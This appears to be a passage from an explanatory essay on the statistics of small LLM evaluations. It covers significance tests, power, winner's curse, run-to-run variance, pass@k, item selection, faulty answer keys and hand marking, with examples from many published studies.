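A can be 92% likely to be better even though the difference is not significant, because the two calculations measure different things. The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the models are equally good. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that A has the higher rate, given the result. A p-value of 0.125 does not mean that the models are equally good, or that there is a 12.5% chance that they are.

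The sign test also requires strong evidence. If A wins all five problems on which the models split, the result is not significant, yet a uniform prior gives a 98.4% probability that A is better. If A wins all six of six, the result is significant and the probability is 99.2%. A probability of 92% is well below both.

The 92% also depends on the priors. With two independent uniform priors, the tester expects the models to differ by 33 points on average before the test. A tester who expects two recent models to be much closer should put more prior weight on small differences, and the same scores would then usually give a probability nearer to 50%.

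Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for unpaired results, is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. For testing A's lead, these priors amount to starting with one imaginary failure for A and one imaginary success for B, which lowers the probability that A is better from 92% to 86%.

A 92% probability that A is better is a good reason to pick it when choosing between two subscriptions at the same price, since little is lost if the choice is wrong. But it is a poor basis for announcing that A is the better model. The size of A's advantage is also uncertain. With the same uniform priors, the probability that A's true rate is at least 10 points higher is about 74%.

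### When twenty items are enough

Engineers often use small tests because they expect large effects. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes a system in which several copies of the company's Claude models search for information together. The team started with about 20 queries that represented real use. They argued that early changes to such a system tend to have dramatic effects, such as a change to the instructions that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%. They advise developers to start testing straight away with a few examples instead of waiting until they can build a test with hundreds.

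Twenty problems are usually enough to detect an improvement from 30% to 80% solved. If the new version solves everything the old one solved, it alone solves 50% of problems, and the old version alone solves none. The sign test then detects the improvement whenever the new version alone solves at least six of the twenty problems, which happens 98% of the time. If the two versions' successes are unrelated, the new version alone solves 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of problems and the old one alone solves 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the test detects the improvement about 83% of the time.

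The post's claim that "just a few test cases" can be enough holds for deciding whether to keep a change, but not for reliably getting a statistically significant result. With five items, the sign test cannot give a significant result, and with ten its power is at most 38% if the old version never wins a split. In that case, though, the new version would still score higher on five items 97% of the time. Developers can reasonably act on that, especially if the change is easy to undo.

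The argument only works when the effect is large, and a developer often doesn't know that beforehand. A test of twenty items can easily find no significant difference even when a change improves the success rate by 20 percentage points. A later company guide, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, but adds that more mature systems may need larger and harder tests to detect smaller effects.

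Twenty items are most clearly too few for comparing frontier models of similar ability. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 80% and another 75%, with 12.5% of items solved only by the stronger model and 7.5% only by the weaker. The sign test on twenty items would detect the stronger model's advantage about 1% of the time. By the formula above, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 630 items.

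Even the largest benchmarks have too few questions to detect very small gaps reliably. In the comparisons of five open models, Kotawala checked whether each benchmark had enough questions for 80% power at the observed gap. The benchmarks had enough for every gap above five points, but not for any gap of two points or less. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 10,042 questions, two of the models were 0.46 points apart, and the sign test gave a p-value of 0.054.

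### Many models and exaggerated winners

When a tester compares more than two models, the one in first place is likely to have been lucky. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 60% and answer independently. Each averages 12 out of 20. The probability that a given model scores 15 or less is 94.9%, so the probability that all ten do is 0.949^10, or 59%. At least one model will therefore score 16 or more in 41% of such tests.

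On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 15.3 and the lowest about 8.6, a gap of nearly seven items even though the models are equally good. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because the models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong.

Statisticians call this overestimate of the top performer the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds the same effect throughout a ranking. Among models of equal ability, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. The paper proposes a way to correct scores and estimate how often each model would hold each rank. In one example, the method estimates that a score is 0.9 points too high and lowers it to 78.3%. The error can be far larger on a twenty-item test, as it was for the ten equal models.

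*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model cannot in general serve for every comparison. The uncertainty about the gap between two models depends on how often exactly one of them solves a problem, which can't be determined from their separate scores.

Testing every pair of models creates more opportunities for false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect two or three significant results even if all ten models were equally good. The sign test produces fewer false alarms than this in small samples, but the risk still grows with every model added.

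The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. To meet that threshold, a model must win at least eleven splits and lose none. Davis's test has three models and therefore three comparisons, so the threshold is 0.0167 and a model needs to win at least seven splits and lose none.

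The Holm correction is less strict and gives the same protection. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In Davis's test the smallest p-value is 0.125, so the tester would stop there.

Both corrections reduce power. Kotawala calculates that allowing for all 45 pairs among ten models multiplies the number of items required by about 2.14. Detecting a 20-point gap would then take about 120 items, instead of 56 for a single comparison. The tester can avoid needing the extra items by naming one comparison before running the test, such as the newest model against the one already in use.

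Many published rankings would change if their compilers made such corrections. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these tests, reanalyses a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

Correction limits false alarms, but a significant result can still overstate the gap between two models. In the earlier example, the true gap was 20 points. With twenty problems, the sign test can only give a significant result if one model leads by at least six problems, or 30 points, so every significant result overstates the gap by at least half. The average gap among significant results is about 36 points, nearly twice the true one.

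The exaggeration is worse when the true gap is smaller. For the models with success rates of 80% and 75%, a significant result shows a gap at least six times the true one, and about 4% of significant results favour the weaker model. If the tester reports only the significant comparisons, readers will see only these inflated gaps.

A tester can get a fairer estimate of the winner's lead by running the top two models again on new problems. The new gap will still be uncertain, but the luck that put one model first on the original problems will no longer inflate it.

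## How much does a model's score change when the test is repeated?

A model tested twice on the same twenty problems rarely gives the same twenty answers, and some of its marks usually change too. Repeating the test with new problems adds another source of variation.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Each token depends on those before it, so a different word near the start can lead to a different method and a different result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had language models try to fix bugs in real software and found that repeated attempts at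 the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how a server groups the requests it handles together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each on 500 tasks. One configuration, the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

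Tools add more variation. A web search can return different pages an hour later, and a program that the model runs may hit a time limit on a busy machine. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports that making time limits three to five times longer on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks, raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. The provider can also change the model or its hidden instructions between two runs without announcing it.

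### Separating the items from the runs

Let p_i be the model's chance of solving item i in a single run. If the tester draws n items at random from the target population and runs each one K times, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = Var(p_i)/n + [mean of p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK)

The first term comes from the choice of items, and is large if the model finds some items in the population much harder than others. The second term comes from the runs. An item that the model always solves or always fails adds nothing to this term, and an item that it solves half the time adds the most. Miller introduced this split to the testing of language models, using the law of total variance, a standard statistical result.

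Suppose a model always solves ten of the twenty problems and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other ten. Its average score is 15, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6 problems. If the same model takes the same test twice, the difference between its two scores has twice the variance of a single score, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 problems. The two scores will differ by at least three problems 26% of the time, and by at least four, the gap between models A and B, 12% of the time.

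If half the items in the target population are certain and half are coin tosses, Var(p_i) is 0.0625 and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.125. The formula then gives these standard deviations for the average score:

| Runs per item | Same twenty items each time | Twenty fresh items each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 6.6 points |
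| 10 | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.6 points |

Five runs give a much better estimate of how the model does on these twenty items. They help less with a claim about the whole population of items, because no number of runs can make up for an unlucky choice of items. In Miller's calculation for a model whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds.

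The standard deviation of 9.7 points in the first row is also what the binomial distribution gives for twenty items and a success rate of 75%, so the intervals for a single score out of twenty already allow for variation between runs. After five runs, treating the 100 answers as 100 separate items would wrongly give a standard deviation of 4.3 points instead of 6.6. The tester should average the five results for each item and calculate the uncertainty from the twenty averages.

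Testing a hundred different items once each would reduce the standard deviation to 4.3 points. A tester with time to mark 100 answers therefore learns more about the population from new items than from repeats. Repeats make sense when good items are harder to find than time for marking.

Repeated runs help more when comparing two models, because both tend to do poorly on the same items. Suppose each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, a twenty-item test with one run per item has 80% power only for gaps of about 40 points or more. Five runs per item lower this to 24 points, and even unlimited runs lower it only to 18.

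Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation. If a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to 0 turns every chance into either 0 or 1, because the model then always gives its more likely answer. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between items triples, and the total for a single run stays the same. Averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. A lower temperature can also change the score. If the chances are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0.

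### How far scores move in practice

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The smallest set was the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems.

One paper reports a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 percentage points, but the upper figure is too high. If p_i is the model's chance of solving problem i, p_i(1 − p_i) is never more than 0.25, so the standard deviation for 30 independent problems can't exceed 9.1 points. The 15 is probably the range from the worst run to the best. In the paper's later results, based on ten runs per model, most of the standard deviations for the 2024 AIME are between 3 and 9 points, or about one to three problems. On a set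 of 500 problems, most are below 2 points. For a test of twenty independent problems, the standard deviation can be at most 11.2 points, or just over two problems.

Variation this large can easily be mistaken for progress. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had developed from a small DeepSeek model, most showed no meaningful improvement over the original. They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. They also found that one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Ten-run averages would typically span about four points even on identical hardware, so the hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

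Newer and larger models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run, but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four runs. Each of five recent models had both passes and failures on between 27% and 42% of tasks.

The worked example's mix of coin tosses and items with certain outcomes is also fairly realistic. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

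On some tests, though, scores vary much more with the choice of items than from run to run. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. With twenty tasks like these, running each task five times instead of once would lower the standard deviation of the average score only from 9.6 points to 8.7. Their estimates of stability also varied. In this experiment, 25% of tasks moved between pass, partial success and fail, but when they ran 50 of the same tasks another five times, 46% did.

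In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta measured the variance due to items and the variance due to runs for a very large number of model pairs. In paired comparisons, the variance due to runs was usually larger, because much of the difference in difficulty between items cancels out. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for the result to be significant with one run per problem. Averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. On another programming test, a higher temperature shifted variance from the items to the runs but left the total about the same, as in Miller's example.

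Wang also shows how to measure the variation between runs. Comparing the total scores of five runs is very imprecise. It is better to look at each item separately. If the model solves an item c times in K runs, the estimate of p_i(1 − p_i) is

(c/K) × (1 − c/K) × K/(K − 1)

For an item with three successes in five runs, the estimated variance is 0.30. Averaging these estimates over the n items and dividing by n gives the run variance of a single score. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of the cruder estimate was about 500 times that of this one.

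A few runs may also not be enough to rank two systems on a single item. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. In comparisons based on three runs each, the combination with the lower average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

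### Average, at least once or every time

After several runs per item, the tester can report the average success rate, the share of items the model solves at least once in k runs, or the share it solves every time. Researchers call the second measure pass@k and the third pass^k. If the model solves an item c times in m runs, the item's contributions to the two measures are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

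pass^k: C(c, k)/C(m, k)

The tester then averages over all items. Suppose the model solves an item in three of five runs and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%, and three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/m)^k gives 84% for pass@2. Lambert warns that this shortcut is biased when there are few runs.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. An example is the comparison between the model from the worked example, which always solves ten items and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other ten, and a steady model that always solves the same 14 and fails the other six.

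| Model | Average | At least once in five runs | Every time in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten certain, ten coin tosses | 75% | 98% | 52% |
| Always the same 14 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first model is better on average and much better if it can try repeatedly, but the steady model is more reliable. If the steady model solved 16 items instead of 14, it would also have the better average, but the number of items it solved at least once would still be lower.

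Real results show similar gaps. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs and only 15.5% in all five. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 planning and optimisation tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the ranking of two models on the 2024 AIME depended on how they were scored. II-Thought beat the model it was based on by 2.5 points on average, but trailed it by 3.5 points when a problem counted as solved if at least one of five runs solved it. Differences this small on 30 problems could be due to chance.

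The right measure depends on how people will use the answers. Someone who asks once and takes the answer should look at the average. Success at least once in k tries (pass@k) matters when there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer, such as a program that checks formal proofs. Success every time (pass^k) matters when a single failure would do serious harm and nobody will check the output. A tester who reports pass@k or pass^k should state k, because pass@k can only rise as k increases and pass^k can only fall.

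### Testing a chat product

People often run small hand-checked tests on a chat website, so the score depends on the product's settings and the date of the test as well as on the model.

One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a question before answering. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups from 0 to 100. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 75 without reasoning and 49 with it. Web search can also change the answers, so Davis treated o4-mini-high with and without search as separate variants.

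Runs can affect one another if a product carries over information from earlier conversations. If the tester corrected a wrong answer in one of them, that correction may improve the next run. Some products also switch automatically between a faster model and a more capable one, so two questions in the same test may go to different models.

Developers usually reach models through a programming interface, or API, which leaves out much of what the chat website adds. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to the websites and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within seconds of each other, between March and May 2026. They ran each prompt five times, always in a new chat with memory off and, where possible, web search off.

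Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API than on the website, and some model rankings changed. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Changing the API's instructions and settings to resemble the website's did not reliably close the gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API used exactly the same version of each model, and an ordinary tester can't either.

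Whether the API or the website produces the higher number depends on the model. In the credibility test, GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 35 through the API and 13 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 15 through the API and 36 on the website. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 website runs but answered 25 every time through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. A reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) therefore covers how researchers accessed each model, which version they used and whether each prompt started a new conversation.

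Products can also change while a test is under way. When Scarso and colleagues first tested Grok 4 on its website, in late October and early November 2025, its ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. About two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. xAI had not documented a version change, and the API's average rating was the same as before. The only public hint was a post Elon Musk shared on 7 November about an update to Grok's hidden instructions. A tester who ran one model before such a change and another after it could mistake the effect of the update for a difference between the models.

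## Which twenty problems should be used?

The intervals and power calculations for a score out of twenty apply to the target population only if the tester draws the problems from it at random, which few testers do.

### Four ways to choose

In a simple random draw, the tester lists every problem in the population and has a computer pick twenty at random. Each problem is equally likely to be picked, so the average score over all possible draws equals the model's score on the whole list. The interval applies only to that list. Twenty exercises drawn from one textbook support a claim about that book's exercises, but not about the subject in general.

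A list to draw the problems from can be hard to get. A company can list last year's customer questions, but nobody has a list of all mathematics problems. When the list is short, the usual interval is wider than it needs to be, because the sample covers much of the list. For n items drawn from N, the standard deviation is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Drawing 20 items from a list of 40 reduces it by 28%.

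In a stratified draw, the tester divides the list into groups, such as topics or levels of difficulty, and draws a fixed number of problems at random from each, so that no group is left out by chance. If the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size, the plain average is still the right estimate, and it is usually more precise than the average from a simple random draw.

If the groups are not sampled in proportion to their share of users' requests, the tester has to weight each group's success rate by that share. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are hard, and the tester draws ten of each. A model that handles nine of the routine requests and four of the hard ones scores 13 out of 20, or 65%, but its estimated success rate on all requests is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. This estimate is slightly less precise than one from twenty randomly drawn requests, but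 the tester learns much more about the hard ones.

Most testers who mark by hand write their own problems, as Davis did. Even a careful author favours certain topics and has a personal idea of what counts as difficult, so another author would write a different set. An interval for such a test applies, at best, to the problems the same person might have written on another day. The score is still accurate for these twenty problems. The answers can also support existence claims and reveal failure types, because neither use requires random sampling.

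Finally, the tester may keep only problems that some model has already failed. This understates success rates and can distort the comparison between models.

### One textbook, several rankings

The choice of problems can change which model scores higher. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models all 253 exercises from *Randomized Algorithms*, a 1995 graduate textbook. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 168 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 157, but Gemini did better in five of the fourteen chapters and tied with Claude in another.

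| Chapters | Exercises | Gemini solved | Claude solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 (Gemini ahead) | 119 | 70 (59%) | 55 (46%) |
| 1 (tied) | 15 | 14 (93%) | 14 (93%) |
| 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 (Claude ahead) | 119 | 73 (61%) | 99 (83%) |
| All | 253 | 157 (62%) | 168 (66%) |

On average, Gemini would solve about 9 of twenty exercises chosen at random from Chapter 12, and Claude about 4. With twenty from Chapter 7, the expected scores are 13 for Gemini and 18 for Claude.

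Some of these differences between chapters are due to chance. The largest lead in any chapter is six exercises, which gives a p-value of 0.031 at best, and that is far from significant when fourteen chapters are compared. The table also exaggerates the contrast by sorting the chapters by winner. But the chapters cover different subjects and clearly differ in difficulty. GPT-5-Thinking, a third model in the study, solved 14 of the 15 exercises in Chapter 1 and only two of the 28 in Chapter 12. The study may also have added to the differences by having each researcher handle one chapter with one model.

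A random draw from the whole book would not favour any chapter, but twenty exercises are too few to show Claude's small lead reliably. If the two models' successes are unrelated within each chapter, Gemini would score higher in about 30% of such draws.

With a stratified draw, the tester has to decide how much each chapter should count. Gemini led in four of the five longest chapters. If every chapter counts equally, Claude averages 72% and Gemini 63%, so the gap grows from four points to nine. Both gaps are correct, but the four-point gap describes a typical exercise in the book, while the nine-point gap describes a typical chapter.

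Leaving out exercises after the test can reverse the result. The study classes 53 of Gemini's attempts and six of Claude's as failed rather than incorrect, apparently because no proof arrived within the 20-minute limit. Without those attempts, Gemini's success rate is 79% and Claude's is 68%. But each model is then scored on a different set of exercises, and the missing ones may well be the hardest for that model.

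The marks are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being compared, judged every proof as right or wrong. People then checked a random 20% of its verdicts, and Cao and colleagues accepted the marking if the disagreement was no more than 20%. Marking errors at that rate could easily account for a four-point lead.

### Keeping the problems that models fail

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each model always solves half the problems in the population and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, so both average 75%. The tester runs A once on a large stock of problems and keeps twenty that it fails. All twenty come from the half that A solves only some of the time, because it never fails the rest.

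On a new run, A solves about ten of the twenty. If both models are inconsistent on the same problems, B also solves about ten. If the problems B is inconsistent on are unrelated to A's, B solves about fifteen, and two equally good models appear to be 25 percentage points apart. If the tester counts the first run as A's result, A scores zero and the gap is even larger.

Screening therefore lowers the scores of all models that resemble the one used to screen, and lowers that model's own score most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured both effects in the small language models of the time. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four existing tests. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After screening with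 the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

The models' ranking also depended on which model the tester used to screen the questions. Nearly every model fell several places when the tester screened with a version of it, and none rose. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the questions that remained, so the comparison came to depend on the most disputable answers.

Filtering in the other direction creates the opposite bias. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of training problems from which the researchers removed everything GPT-5 could not solve, and acknowledges that the set would probably favour GPT-5's family of models if used as a benchmark.

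First Proof's second batch is a milder case. The organisers wanted research problems that no standard approach or nearby published proof would solve (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). In April 2026 the mathematicians who contributed the problems tried them on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the ten problems that went into the test.

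This probably makes the scores lower than they would be for unpublished research problems in general. But the organisers dropped only two candidates at this stage, which limits the direct effect. A system that solved five of the ten problems could at best have solved seven of twelve, which would raise its score from 50% to 58%. Contributors who knew about the screening may also have held back their easier problems, but nobody can measure that indirect effect.

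The screening may also tilt the comparison against Princeton's Momus, one of the four systems tested. Momus is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed every problem in the test when the contributors screened them. Two of the other systems rely mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and the third is that model itself. The contributors did not screen the problems with GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available on terms that guaranteed the provider would keep no data.

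This handicap is less serious than it sounds, because again only two problems had been dropped. Gemini would have failed the other ten in the preliminary tests even without the screening, and those failures are evidence about its ability. The bias would have been much larger if the organisers had kept ten problems out of a hundred. Models closely related to GPT-5.5 Pro had also failed all ten, so the other systems probably shared some of the disadvantage. Separately, Momus's developers reported signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so a low score for Momus could have several causes.

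The choice of problems also complicates comparisons over time. First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, had ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the five systems' results. They range from nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, which had also entered the second batch, to none for Humanize. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the marking rules changed. For the same reason, a higher score in October than in June does not by itself show that a system improved.

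### Can a clever choice beat a random one?

If random sampling is so imprecise with twenty items, a tester might hope to find twenty that stand in for a whole benchmark. An early attempt, by Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory, which testing companies use to analyse school and university entrance exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

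1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability, β reflects the item's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Polo and colleagues estimated these values from earlier models' answers and grouped items with similar values. They kept one typical item from each group and weighted it in proportion to the group's size. With 100 items chosen by methods of this kind, they could estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, to within about two points on average.

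A hundred items are still too many for most people who mark by hand. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested subsets as small as ten items, using the published results of several hundred models. For each selection method, they measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for the subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

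With ten items from MMLU, that gap was 20 points for a random draw and 12.5 points for the tinyBenchmarks method. The best method, Anchor Points, reduced it to three points. It groups questions by how confident earlier models were in the correct answer and keeps the question at the centre of each group. On three harder benchmarks, the smallest gaps that any choice of ten items could resolve were 3.5, 6 and 6.5 points.

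Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a much lower standard than finding a significant difference. In the earlier example of a 20-point gap, A scores higher on twenty random items about 94% of the time, but the sign test detects the gap only 20% of the time.

Choosing items carefully therefore beats choosing them at random when the test is very small, but the advantage disappears as the test grows. With about 250 items, a random draw did roughly as well as the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could detect gaps of two points or less. When Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of the same size using 25 chosen items, though, no method could reliably order pairs less than five points apart, and about half the pairs were that close.

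These methods are also of little use to someone writing new problems, because they require many earlier models' answers to every item in the full set. Yauney and colleagues used 300 such models in most of their reported results. A tester could apply the methods to an existing benchmark and mark the chosen items by hand, but the items would be public, and the test could not measure anything the benchmark leaves out.

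A random sample requires no earlier results, but it needs more questions. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) scored two small models on random samples of 50 to 500 questions from a language-understanding test in 16 African languages. Scores varied most with samples of 50 to 100 questions and stabilized at around 300, the minimum they recommend. The sample size needed for a stable average varied by language. For one model, it was 200 questions in Shona and more than 500 in Wolof.

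Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small samples make models look better than they are, because accuracy in some languages, such as Yoruba, fell as the samples grew. This is unlikely to be a general effect, since a random sample of any size has the same expected score as the full set. Scores on small samples should be too low about as often as too high. The decline in Yoruba may just reflect which questions came up in a limited number of draws.

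### Leaked, uninformative and faulty items

Leaked items, whose answers may be in a model's training data or can be found online, are poor choices whichever method the tester uses. First Proof rejected two candidates, one of them at the author's request after a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. If both models can give the leaked answer, the item raises both scores without helping to separate them. If only one model has web search, it may get the item right and the other get it wrong for that reason alone.

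Problems that are too easy or too hard for both models add little to a comparison, because the models usually both solve them or both fail. If the models succeed independently and each has a 50% chance of solving each problem, their results will differ on about ten of twenty problems. At a 95% success rate, they will differ on about two, well short of the six needed for a significant result. In the first chapter of the algorithms textbook, Claude and Gemini each solved 14 of 15 exercises, so their results could have differed on at most two.

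The obvious remedy is to try the items on some models first and drop any that nearly all the models pass or nearly all fail. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 15 filters of this kind. The loosest keeps items with an average pass rate between 5% and 95%, and the narrowest left too few items to be useful. The models used for screening should not be in the comparison, and preferably should not be close relatives of those that are, to avoid bias from the screening. The remaining items will no longer represent the original population, so scores on them cannot be used to estimate the models' overall success rates.

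If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong, and on a twenty-item test each such error lowers a model's score by five percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a 28-question high school statistics exam whose key had two wrong answers. The researchers found them by rechecking every question that at most one model had got right.

Benchmark questions that a strong model fails are especially likely to be faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 250 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in another 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a mistake in only 12. Twenty questions drawn at random from these 250 would include about eleven faulty ones and only one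 that the model had answered incorrectly.

Correcting such faults does not always change the ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions and flagged 125 as doubtful. Removing these raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged. But on PHYBench, one of the physics benchmarks, correction moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last of three models to first, mainly because the original grader had not recognised equivalent forms of the same formula.

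However, GPT-5.6-Sol's final lead on PHYBench was only 0.3 points, and the way Ansari and colleagues chose which questions to check may have helped the model. They removed defective questions only from those it had failed, so any question on which its answer matched a wrong answer key stayed in the test. With twenty problems, a tester can avoid this bias by checking every answer key, including those for problems the models appear to have solved.

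## How far can marking by hand be trusted?

Two careful people can mark the same twenty answers differently, even with a correct answer key. To mark a single numerical answer, they only have to compare it with the key. But people mark by hand mostly because the answers are proofs, explanations or advice, which require judgement.

### What the marker decides

An answer may be right except for one missing case, and the marker must then decide how much credit to give, if any. A question may also have two readings, and the model may answer the one the question's author did not intend. Both difficulties arose in Davis's two disputed marks for o3.

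Marking only pass or fail avoids the question of how much credit to give, but it treats very different failures alike. On a geometry problem in First Proof's second batch, one AI system made real progress and labelled its proof incomplete. Another quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees rejected both.

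A right conclusion can also rest on a faulty argument. Another problem in the batch was whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it can't, but its proof treated a published result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. All three referees rejected the proof. Someone who looked only at the conclusion would have passed it, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

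### Four precautions

The tester writes a rubric before seeing any answers, so that the answers, however impressive, can't change the standard they are marked against. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Morjaria and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 mark 60 short answers to medical questions. Its marks were 0.37 to 0.47 points higher than human marks on a five-point scale when it had no question-specific rubric, but the difference disappeared when it had one.

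Blind marking, in which the marker doesn't know which model wrote an answer, stops expectations about a model from affecting its marks. Suppose models A and B each solve 12 of 20 problems, and the marker believes A is better. If the marker gives A the benefit of the doubt on two of its eight wrong answers and is strict with B, the scores become 14 and 12. Removing the names doesn't always hide which model wrote an answer, because a marker who often uses chat models may recognise one by its headings or stock phrases.

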